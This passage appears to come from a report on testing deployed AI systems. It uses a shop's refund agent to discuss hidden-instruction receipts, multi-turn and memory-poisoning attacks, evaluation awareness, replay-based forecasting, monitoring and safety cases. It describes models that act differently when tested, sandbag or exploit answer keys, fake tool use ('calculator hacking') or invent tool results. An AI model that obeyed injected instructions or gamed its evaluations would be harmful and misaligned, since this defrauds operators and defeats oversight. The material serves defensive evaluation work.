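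An attacker can also spread a harmful request over many innocent-looking messages and learn something from each refusal, as Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective article that draws on other people's research. A system that passes a test of single messages may fail in a long conversation. The shop's specification calls for receipts and messages in varied wording but does not mention conversations, so the engineers may never have tested one.

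### Evaluation awareness

A customer named "Test Customer 14" orders a $20 mug and attaches a receipt with a hidden instruction to refund $180. A person would guess that this was a test, and a language model may too. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that somebody is testing it. Most of the available measurements cover only whether a model recognises a test, not whether it acts on that recognition.

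Researchers measure whether a model recognises a test in three ways. The simplest is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer and count how often it mentions a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites several such counts. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs of one kind of test. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 put the rate at 20% early in training and 80% later. These counts are a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time.

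The second way to test whether a model can recognise an evaluation is to ask it. Li and colleagues assembled 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked up to five questions, such as whether the exchange served a real need or was meant to assess the model. A record's score is the share of answers that called it an evaluation. They summarised the scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

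AUROC is a better guide here than the raw answers, because models often label real sessions as evaluations too. In a separate experiment with real coding sessions, Li and colleagues found that models answered "evaluation" between 41% and 60% of the time, depending on which company's model had taken part in the session. Researchers who collect real sessions from different companies' models may therefore get different rankings. Asking a model directly probably gives an upper limit on what it would detect unprompted, provided it answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

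The third way is to examine a model's internal values. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on six models whose internal values are open to researchers. In all six, a simple classifier that reads those values could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

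If a model does act on its recognition that it is being tested, the shop's measured failure rate can be too low or too high. It is too low if the model behaves well because it thinks it is in a test. It is too high if the model concludes that the shop and the money are imaginary and follows the hidden instruction because nothing it does seems to matter. In tests of ability, a model may deliberately do badly, or it may find and exploit the answer key. The shop therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a safety margin unless it knows in which direction awareness changes its own agent's behavior.

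A model's recognition that it is being tested can change its behaviour, but there is evidence that the effect is often small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' stated awareness of a test had only a limited effect on what they did. It also cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models. The gap is roughly the difference between how often a model goes along with requests when it believes its answers are being observed and when it doesn't. However, Li and colleagues list experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signs of awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour.

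Whether "not by much" is good enough depends on the failure rate the shop can accept. A researcher studying whether models fake good behaviour can reasonably treat a gap of one percentage point as negligible, but the shop wants a failure rate below 1%, so a gap that size could turn a pass into a fail. The shop would need about 1,550 independent attempts in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% in an obvious test to 1.5% in a realistic one, at the usual 5% significance level.

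A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't affect the payment check, because the code does the same calculation either way. An engineer may have left a test mode in the code that skips the approval step, but an assessor can find that by reading the code, whereas she can't find a model's suspicions that way. The employees who approve held refunds may also behave differently when they expect a test. If the shop tells its refunds team that auditors are coming on Tuesday, the team will probably read every request that day, even if it usually doesn't.

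### Changes after the test

Even if the first four premises are true on the day of the test, they can become false later. The provider may replace the model, and the shop may rewrite the agent's instructions or give it a new tool. Customers and attackers also change, often without notice.

A change made for one purpose can affect unrelated behavior. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained models further to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Before Christmas, the shop might add a line to its agent's instructions asking it to be friendlier. That is a much milder change than further training, so the study doesn't show that the agent would become easier to fool. But it does suggest that the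 shop shouldn't assume the agent will stay as hard to fool, or rely on a general benchmark to detect a difference.

Many companies don't know what an update has done to their product. In Lu and colleagues' small survey of 27 companies that sell AI products, 63% had little confidence that they could tell whether a new model improved their product. About 70% left testing to developers as a side task, and a quarter had no explicit criteria. Some of the companies that supplied tasks for AlphaEval also raised their standards during the project as agents improved, so an unchanged agent can fail a later test.

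An agent with a memory changes a little with every conversation. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that stored notes can become "silently authoritative" because the agent later treats them as established facts. A customer might mention in March that the shop has approved him for refunds without receipts. If the agent saves this as a note and reads it again in June, it no longer looks like a customer's claim. An engineer who starts every test attempt with an empty memory won't see this failure. Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that the research doesn't establish how common such failures are in live systems.

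The inputs can change too. If the shop starts selling in another country, receipts will arrive in a language the test didn't include. Bengio and colleagues note that people can sometimes get past safeguards by using a language that was rare in the model's training data. They also argue that testers can't anticipate every way a system will fail, because people find too many uses for it.

Some changes improve security. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that CAISI tested resisted known attacks much better than the previous version did. The shop can also pin its model and repeat the test when something on its list of changes occurs. But pinning keeps only the model fixed. An attack invented in November can still work on a version that passed in June, and the shop misses any protection the newer version would have added.

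### The premises applied to the two refund controls

For each control, the shop can write down what would have to be true for its test result to carry over:

| Premise | Payment check (enforced) | Disregard of hidden instructions (behavioural) |
|---|---|---|
| Same system | The live tool runs the tested code with the limit at $200, and the agent can't give away money by any other route | The live agent has the same model, instructions, attachment reader, memory and settings |
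| Similar users and inputs | Every amount arrives in dollars and under the right customer's name | The test covered the photographs, languages and long conversations that customers actually send |
| Attackers try no harder | Nobody collects refunds through several accounts or deceives the refunds team | No attack in circulation is much better than the engineers' best one |
| Same behaviour outside tests | The code has no test mode, and the refunds team reads requests when nobody is watching | The model doesn't recognise the test, or doesn't act on it |
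| No relevant changes | The code, the limit, the access rights and the agent's other tools stay the same | The model, instructions, tools and memory stay the same, and so do customers and attackers |

The payment check can also have some of these problems. If the shop opens a British branch and the tool reads a refund of £200 as 200, it will pay out more than $200 without approval. A customer with five accounts can collect $1,000 in a month, because the code adds up refunds by account and doesn't link accounts held by the same person. Both faults are serious, but an engineer can find them by asking where the amount comes from and what counts as a customer, then fix them and check the fix. Most of the entries in the middle column are facts about the shop's own software and staff, which the shop can look up or observe.

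The shop can only estimate several entries in the right-hand column, because they are facts about strangers or about the inside of a model. Suppose the agent's true failure rate on the kinds of receipt in the test is 0.3%. Then somebody posts a new kind that works 81% of the time, like the best attack in CAISI's tests, and it soon makes up one in twenty of the doctored receipts the shop gets. The overall failure rate becomes 0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 81%, or about 4.3%. With 400 doctored receipts a month and a loss of $160 on each success, the shop loses about $2,800 a month. The test had led it to expect a loss of less than $640, and ten thousand more attempts with the old kinds of receipt would not have changed that forecast.

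The payment check also limits how much the shop can lose if the shop is wrong about the model. Even if the agent obeyed every hidden instruction, one account could take at most $200 in 30 days without an employee's approval. The largest possible loss from hidden instructions then depends mainly on how many accounts a dishonest customer can open, and the shop can also test its control on opening accounts.

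## Measuring a system under production conditions

Suppose the shop wants to move its refund agent to a newer model. The engineers' invented receipts are a poor guide to how that model will treat real customers, but the shop can give it last month's conversations, including the vague complaints and blurred photographs, and read the replies. OpenAI has tried this on a large scale and published how far its predictions were from what happened afterwards.

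### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls the method deployment simulation. It has six steps:

1. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in use and strips out identifying details.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, which removes the old model's reply and everything after it.
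3. The candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes a new reply.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and the team adds any important ones to its list.
5. Graders, which are language models with fixed instructions, label every reply. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast for that failure.
6. After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the team compares the rates with the forecast.

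For example, if the candidate falsely claims in 12 of 100,000 replies to have searched the web, the forecast is 12 false claims per 100,000 replies. The last step is rare in AI evaluation, where most test results are never compared with a number that could prove them wrong.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports results from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, either disallowed content, such as hate speech, or misaligned actions, such as inventing a tool's result. They excluded business customers, developers who use the API, users who hadn't agreed to this use of their data, and all conversations with file attachments. The results are therefore not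 direct evidence about the attacks on the shop, which hide instructions in attachments.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested whether the simulation could predict if a given misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing method, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%).

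Those 13 cases come from three launches. Only four are from GPT-5.4, and the simulation was right on all four while the difficult prompts were right on two. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, which the prompts had not elicited from any of the models, so they could not predict a change in it. When small changes are included, the gap narrows, with the simulation right on 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts on 16.

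Forecasting the rate is harder. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15. Some forecasts were much worse. GPT-5.1 had introduced a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11 per 100,000 under GPT-5.2 to 1.7 under GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2.

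To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This kept the model and the users the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the software around the model. That difference explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The system tested differed slightly from the system in use, and this mattered more than changes in what users wrote. Williams and colleagues suspect a mismatch between two sampling pipelines, which they have since fixed.

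The simulation did not clearly beat the simple forecast that nothing would change. It came closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and a statistical test found no overall advantage (p = 0.66). It did better where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, coming closer in 8 of 11 cases, compared with 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but they can't tell beforehand which rates will change, and OpenAI concedes that a predicted jump might be an artefact of the method.

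The published comparisons for GPT-5.4 use forecasts registered after the model's release, so nobody could have used those forecasts in deciding whether to release it. The team had registered an earlier set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the software and registered the new set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The March forecasts did better than the difficult prompts on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

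The search for unknown failures has succeeded once. When the researchers retrospectively simulated GPT-5.1's launch, the audit found calculator hacking, which OpenAI had not been tracking at the time. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly common, so the result doesn't show how well the audit would find a rare failure.

### Whether the model notices

A model answering a real user's message has few clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They asked the model directly and searched its written reasoning for remarks about a test of its alignment and for any thinking about oversight, which they call metagaming.

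| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels it an evaluation when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The model could often recognize the conventional tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out ChatGPT or doing their homework. This is probably the paper's most useful result for the shop, because an engineer can replay last month's messages without the extra work of inventing a convincing customer.

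### Agents and their tools

Replay is harder when the model can act. An agent that can delete files or send emails could do the damage the test is meant to predict, so an unreleased agent should not run on live systems. But if its tools return nothing, the agent soon gets stuck and the session stops resembling real use.

OpenAI's answer is to have another language model play the part of the tools. The team tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which its own employees had used Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.4 had run the original sessions, and the researchers replayed them with GPT-5.5 before its release. The model that imitated the tools had four kinds of help:

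- the original session, so that a repeated request could get the same result, including the same breakdowns;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no network;
- a searchable collection of earlier tool requests and responses;
- permission to read from network services, but not to change anything in them.

The researchers then showed pairs of session endings, one real and one simulated, to a judge built on GPT-5.4. When the simulator had none of the extra help, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it had all of the help, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. A better judge might still find differences, but GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at close to its real rates when it replayed its own sessions with simulated tools.

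This kind of replay, however realistic, tests how a model behaves rather than whether a control is enforced. Suppose a payment tool holds refunds above $200 for approval, and a replayed refund agent asks for $5,000. A language model imitating the tool will probably return "held for approval", because the real tool did so in the old records. It would return the same response if an engineer had deleted the limit yesterday, because the replay never runs the code that contains it. Connecting the replay to a test copy of the payment tool would run that code, but somebody would still have to check the live tool.

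Replay has other limits, most of which OpenAI states itself:

- It can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it.
- It covers a single reply, so the user never reacts to what the new model said. (Preliminary experiments with longer exchanges did not improve the forecasts.)
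- Users may behave differently once the new model is out, especially if it can do new things.
- The graders detect some kinds of deception by reading the model's reasoning, which future models may write less openly.

Replay tests only a single reply, which is a particular problem for attacks. A customer whose doctored receipt fails against the new model may rewrite it and try again, and the old model's records do not contain that second attempt. OpenAI recommends replay as a supplement to red-teaming.

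### Public conversations as a substitute

An outside auditor doesn't have access to OpenAI's conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tries the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared the rates with those in recent ChatGPT traffic.

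The old conversations gave rough forecasts. 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, for failures whose frequencies varied by a factor of up to 10,000. In the main paper, which covers fewer models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

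The predictions were worst for six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents: claiming to have finished work, promising to work in the background, making up facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and hiding uncertainty. They report errors for this group about 37 times those for the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they report for misalignment categories in general, so they presumably calculated the two figures differently, and the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Some gap is to be expected, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

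Outsiders also can't read the private reasoning of most commercial models. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, although the error for hidden uncertainty roughly tripled. Old data therefore seem to handicap an auditor more than missing reasoning does.

The researchers could measure these errors because they work at OpenAI and had the real rates. They then applied WildChat to 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 as the judge. The 11 models that also appear in an earlier ranking made with Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated alignment audits, came out in nearly the same order. But both rankings could still be poor guides to real use, and nobody outside the other companies can check how often their models fail with customers.

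### Scripted tests, attackers and ordinary users together

NIST sought realistic evidence another way, by having people use the applications in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three kinds of testing. Model testing confirms that an application can do what its maker claims, red-teaming puts it under stress, and field testing investigates how people engage with it in regular use. NIST expected field testing to show what content people were actually exposed to, and how often and for whom the effect was good or bad, which neither scripted tests nor determined attackers can show.

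*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1. Each application had one of three jobs: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for protecting confidential information; planning meals around a person's diet; or planning a trip without inventing facts. NIST (2025) counted a guardrail as violated if the application released something it should have withheld or withheld something it should have released. The shop's specification likewise counts both unjustified refunds and wrongly refused ones.

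Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations. In the uncalibrated labels, they answered whether a guardrail had failed with "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. An organization that plans to have staff read transcripts should expect some cases that they can't decide.

NIST combined the annotators' labels with questionnaires from the human testers and converted everything to a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) presents the scores for three applications, based on 19 field testers, 51 red-teamers and 196 annotated sessions.

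| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The scores are comparable only within a row, because each application had a different task. The meal planner looked worst in the scripted test and best with ordinary users, while the television guide looked best in the scripted test and worst with ordinary users. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations for the meal planner: users may have missed problems that the annotators saw, the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or the script may not resemble real use. The pilot can't show which explanation is correct. The scripted meal test had eight prompts, one of which asked for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", and the scores have no margins of error.

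The television guide's results suggest that users may not report failures reliably. Field testers' answers about whether the application had revealed spoilers convert to a risk of 0, but annotators who read sessions from the same level of testing scored guardrail violations at 3.26. The testers may not have recognised a spoiler for a series they hadn't seen, or the guide may have withheld harmless information, which also counts as a violation. The testers did find the guide unhelpful and incomplete.

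ARIA's field testing is closer to real use than scripted testing is, but its users were still following instructions such as "suppose you want to plan a meal", so a meal plan that overlooked a nut allergy put nobody at risk. The method has continued past the pilot, and in September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for evaluations in the same style.

### Checks on the live system

Replay and field testing both run before the live service or alongside it. The shop also needs to know whether its controls work today, with the current code, access rights and staff. The shop and the figures in the rest of this discussion of live checks are invented.

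A planted case is a test that the shop slips into its live traffic without telling the staff who handle it. For example, an engineer opens an account under an ordinary name, buys a $20 mug and sends in a receipt with a hidden instruction to refund $180. If the agent requests $180 from the payment tool, the control has failed, and the money goes to a bank account that the shop owns. The engineer then uses another account to request $250 without a good reason. The tool should hold that request, and whoever is on duty in the refunds team should reject it. A single case like this tests the live code, the list of approvers and the approver's attention, none of which a test copy covers.

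Planting test cases takes some care. The payment tool keeps a 30-day total, so an account that has already had $200 in refunds will trigger the check for an amount that should have gone straight through. If every planted order is for a mug, the refunds team will learn to spot them, and perhaps the model will too. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted cases so they don't end up in the fraud figures.

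For the payment check, one correct result is strong evidence that the live code is running. For the behavioural control, planted cases are too few to measure a low failure rate. Supporting a failure rate below 1% takes 300 doctored receipts. At 25 a month, the shop would need a year to reach that number, and the agent would have changed several times by then. But if the attachment reader breaks and the agent starts to obey half the hidden instructions, a handful of planted receipts will almost certainly reveal the problem.

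Reviewing logs covers what real customers do. For OpenAI's comparison after release, Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks in March 2026. They found that a typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's adjustments during a deployment may explain part of the weekly variation. One good week after a launch is therefore weak evidence about the following month.

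A small random sample will probably miss a rare failure. Of the shop's 50,000 refund requests a month, perhaps four end in a payment because of hidden instructions. If staff read 500 requests chosen at random, they have about a 4% chance of seeing one of the four. Code can compare every refund with the price of the order and list all those that are too large. Staff can then read a random sample of the remaining requests to look for failures that the comparison doesn't cover. If they find nothing wrong in 500 of those, there could still be about 300 failures among the 50,000, so the sample rules out only a widespread problem.

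The shop must also log the text that the model received, because a reviewer who opens a doctored receipt can't see the white text. The log also needs the model's version, the instructions it had at the time and each call to the payment tool.

Finally, the shop needs an alarm for a control that has stopped running. A week without held refunds may mean that no customer asked for much money, or that somebody switched the check off for the Christmas rush. To distinguish these cases, the payment tool can write a record every time it runs the check, including when it pays. Separate code then matches payments to records and raises an alarm at the first payment without one. The shop can also send a planted refund of $200.01 every hour and raise an alarm if the tool doesn't hold it. This hourly test alone would reveal that the check was off within about an hour, whereas the shop might otherwise not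 find out until it did its accounts in January.

The behavioural control has no single switch to watch, but the shop can still raise an alarm when the model version or the instructions differ from the approved ones. Alarms are controls too, so someone should occasionally stop the payment check on purpose, at a quiet hour with payments paused, to see whether its alarm goes off.

### The case of automated driving

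Once the shop has logs, its managers will want to draw conclusions from them. Companies that test self-driving cars have had to publish operational data for years, and people have often drawn conclusions that the data don't support. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of driving data to show how this happens.

California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. Miles per disengagement is a poor way to rank the companies. A company that tests on empty suburban roads will have fewer disengagements than one that tests in the middle of San Francisco, and a cautious company that tells its drivers to take over early will have more. The reports also left out driving in other states,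 on private roads and in simulation. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says the reports describe each company's own activity and are not comparisons between companies. The state has since changed what it collects.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, collects reports of crashes instead. A crash is closer to what people mean by "unsafe", but some reports are incomplete or unverified, several can describe the same crash, and some companies learn more than others about what happened to their cars. Above all, the reports don't include how far the cars drove. Suppose company A's cars crash 20 times in 10 million miles and company B's crash 5 times in 1 million. A would report four times as many crashes, even though its cars crash less often per mile (2 crashes per million miles, compared with 5 for B).

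Kusano and colleagues compared crashes over 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis with a benchmark for human drivers. Lin and colleagues regard this as stronger evidence than counts of crashes, because it relates crashes to the distance driven. The comparison still depends on whether the benchmark covers similar streets, weather and kinds of crash. The distance is also too short to assess fatal crashes. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate, human drivers would average 0.07 fatal crashes in 7.14 million miles, so a record without any would be almost no evidence about deaths. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to support the claim that the cars do better.

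Waymo's involvement creates a conflict of interest that is hard to avoid. The company runs the cars, so it has the best data and also the most to gain from a good result. Excluding it would leave outsiders with crash counts but no mileage data. Lin and colleagues recommend that operators disclose their definitions and methods, and that outsiders get controlled access to the data and repeat the analysis where they can.

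### Four mismatches and an evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues sort these problems into four mismatches between a record and what someone else concludes from it. A construct mismatch is a lack of construct validity, as when people read disengagements as a measure of safety. An exposure mismatch is a count of events without the number of opportunities for them to occur. A domain mismatch is a lack of external validity, as when someone uses driving in Phoenix to support a claim about driving in snow. In a capture mismatch, differences in who records what, and how, look like differences between the systems.

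The shop could make all four mistakes in one sentence. Suppose its fraud team confirmed eight bad refunds in October, when the agent ran on the old model, and four in November, when it ran on the new one. A manager reports that the new agent is twice as safe. But customers sent 800 doctored receipts in October and 400 in November, so the rate was 1% in both months. The fraud team may also have been too busy in late November to investigate small cases. The team counts every kind of bad refund, including those in which a customer lied about a broken mug and hid no instructions. And if the manager means that the new agent will be safer in the shop's British branch, neither month's data provides evidence about that.

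To prevent this, Lin and colleagues propose an evaluation contract, a written statement of the assumptions that connect a set of data to a claim. The evaluator begins with the claim and then works out what data it needs, where the usual practice is to begin with whatever data exist. Their list of requirements splits off a fifth item, governance, from the problem of capture. A contract for the shop might look like this:

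| | What the contract has to state | The shop's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The decision or comparison that the data should support | The new agent obeys hidden instructions less often than the old one did |
| Construct | Which recorded outcome represents the property | A call to the payment tool for more than the order justifies, on a receipt with hidden text |
| Exposure | The number of opportunities | All receipts with hidden text, including those the agent handled correctly |
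| Domain | The conditions that the claim covers | American customers, October and November, recorded versions of the model and instructions |
| Capture | How events enter the data | Code scans every attachment for text that a person can't see, in both months; staff review the cases it finds under the same written rules |
| Governance | Who has access, who chose the comparison and who can check it | The engineers choose the comparison in September; an outside assessor can repeat the count from the logs |

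The entry for exposure shows why the shop should write the contract before the agent goes live. The fraud team hears about receipts that worked, but nobody complains about the ones the agent correctly ignored. Unless the software was scanning attachments in October, the shop can't work out how many it ignored. Lin and colleagues make the same point about deployed systems in general and want developers to plan their records together with the claims they may later need to support.

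The contract is a proposal that Lin and colleagues have not tried on a real system, and it sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough. It is still useful for reading published results. OpenAI's forecasts, for instance, are strong on exposure, because they are rates per 100,000 replies, and fairly strong on capture, because the same graders labelled the replayed and the real conversations. On domain, they cover ChatGPT users who shared their data and attached no files. On governance, OpenAI chose the categories, ran the graders and holds the conversations.

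### What each method would reveal about the refund agent

When the shop changes models, it should replay all of the roughly 400 doctored receipts it has identified from last month. If the new model passes on every one, the plausible failure rate for receipts like these is at most about 0.75%. A random 5,000 of the shop's 50,000 requests would include only about 40 with hidden instructions, so even if the model passed on all of those, a failure rate of up to 7% would remain plausible. The shop should use the random sample to see how the new model treats honest customers.

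The different methods detect different faults, and at different times:

| What goes wrong | Replay of old conversations | Planted cases | Logs of live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model obeys hidden instructions more often | Reveals it before release, for attacks already on record | Reveal it only if the increase is large | Reveal it after release, when the shop has paid |
| The new model refuses honest customers with blurred photographs | Reveals it before release | Reveal it only if testers think of sending such photographs | Reveal it if staff review refusals as well as payments |
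| An engineer switches off the payment check | Doesn't reveal it | Reveal it within the hour | Reveal it at the first payment without a matching record |
| The refunds team approves requests without reading them | Doesn't reveal it | Reveal it when the team approves a request it should reject | Suggest it, for example through forty approvals in a minute |
| A new kind of doctored receipt spreads online | Doesn't reveal it until the receipts are on record | Reveal it only once testers copy the new kind | Reveal it after the first losses, if the refund exceeds the price of the order |

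The new kind of receipt is the hardest of these faults to catch early, because the shop's first evidence of it will probably be a loss. But the shop can limit how long the losses go on by having code compare refunds with order prices every night. An engineer can then see the first successful receipt the next morning, plant copies of it that afternoon to measure how often it works, and add it to the set used to test every later model.

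## How test results become evidence for a claim

Suppose the bank behind the shop's payment tool asks for evidence that the refund agent is safe to use, and the shop replies "two unjustified requests in 630 attempts". At 95% confidence, that result supports the claim that the agent follows fewer than 1% of the hidden instructions in receipts like those tested. It refutes the claim that the agent never follows them. It provides no evidence about whether the payment tool holds large refunds, because the hidden instructions were all for small ones. The bank can't use the result until somebody states a claim and explains how the result bears on it.

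### Sufficient, relevant and reliable evidence

Auditors judge evidence by its quantity and quality. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, calls these "sufficiency" and "appropriateness", and defines appropriateness as relevance and reliability.

An auditor needs more evidence when the risk is higher, and less when the evidence is better. But more evidence of the same type, such as more receipts with white text, can't make up for poor quality.

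Relevance depends partly on timing and detail. A result from June is weak evidence about a model that the shop installed in August, and a monthly total of refunds can't show whether a specific refund was approved. Relevance also depends on the direction of the test. An assessor who picks entries from the payment check's own log and looks for the matching payments will never find a payment that bypassed the check. To find one, she has to start from the bank statement and look for the matching log entries.

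Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable independent source rather than from inside the company, and when the auditor obtains it directly rather than second-hand. If she uses the company's own data, she must test whether they are accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep them that way. The shop's engineers might hand her a spreadsheet of 630 attempts, all correctly scored. To check that it is complete, she could ask the model's provider for the month's usage. If the agent made three times as many calls as 630 attempts would need, the engineers may have run the test three times and reported the best run.

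Two more of the PCAOB's rules are easy to break by accident. The first is that an auditor can't apply results from hand-picked items to the whole population. If the shop's staff examine the 50 most suspicious receipts of the month, they may well find failures, but they can't use those results to calculate the failure rate for all the month's receipts. The second is that evidence includes information that contradicts the company's claims. If the agent fails on fewer than 1% of receipts in the laboratory and on 5% in a replay of last month's conversations, the auditor has to find out why the figures differ, rather than average them or pick one.

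### What a test record has to contain

An outsider can judge these qualities only if the shop kept the right records. A third party can use the items below to check the original result without repeating the test, though most of them are also needed to repeat it.

| Item | What the shop keeps | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact versions of the model, the harness and the payment tool | Whether customers use the system that the engineers tested |
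| Configuration | System instructions, tools, settings and the contents of the agent's memory | Whether the tested agent had protections that the live one lacks |
| Data | Every receipt and message, its origin, and whether engineers had used it for tuning | Whether the attacks cover the kinds in the claim |
| Raw outputs | The full transcript of each attempt, with every call to the payment tool | Whether the scores match what the agent did |
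| Scoring | The grader's code or instructions, and the pass rule with its date | Whether somebody moved the pass rule after seeing the results |
| Exclusions | Every attempt left out, with the reason | Whether the result depends on leaving them out |
| Failures | The transcripts of failed attempts, and any earlier runs | Whether the failures have a common cause |

Companies are probably most tempted to leave out the last two. Suppose the engineers really made 645 attempts, and 15 crashed before the agent reached a decision. Leaving out the crashed attempts may be reasonable, but if the agent would have obeyed the hidden instruction in all 15, the observed failure rate would be 17 in 645, or 2.6%, instead of 0.3%. An outsider with the crash logs can judge how likely that outcome is.

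The failure rate for one kind of attack can be much higher than the overall rate. If both failures came from forged notes from a manager, and only 40 of the 630 attempts used such notes, the agent failed on 5% of those attempts, and the 95% upper bound for that kind of attack is about 15%.

Kasneci and Kasneci want similar records for live actions. For each one, they would log the evidence the agent used, any signs of uncertainty at the time, and the rule that authorised the action. For a $180 refund, the shop would also log the rule that totals up to $200 need no approval.

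The shop can't publish all of this, because the records contain customers' details and its private test receipts would lose their value if made public. It can still show the records and receipts to an outside assessor in confidence.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that sets out every step from the evidence to the claim. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a UK defence standard's definition of a safety case. Under that definition, a safety case is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", and the argument must concern a given application in a given environment.

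A case needs a claim specific enough to be false, evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports it. A good case also lists the known objections, with an answer to each or an admission that there isn't one. For the payment check, the claim might be that the live tool holds every refund that takes a customer above $200. The evidence is the boundary tests the engineers ran on a copy of the tool. The argument is that ordinary code treats all amounts above the limit alike. An obvious objection is that the live tool may be running different code. The shop can answer it with the planted refund of $200.01 it sends every hour.

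Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is "acceptably safe" to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. Neither definition sets the acceptable level, which is probably right, because that level depends on who bears the risk and what they get in return.

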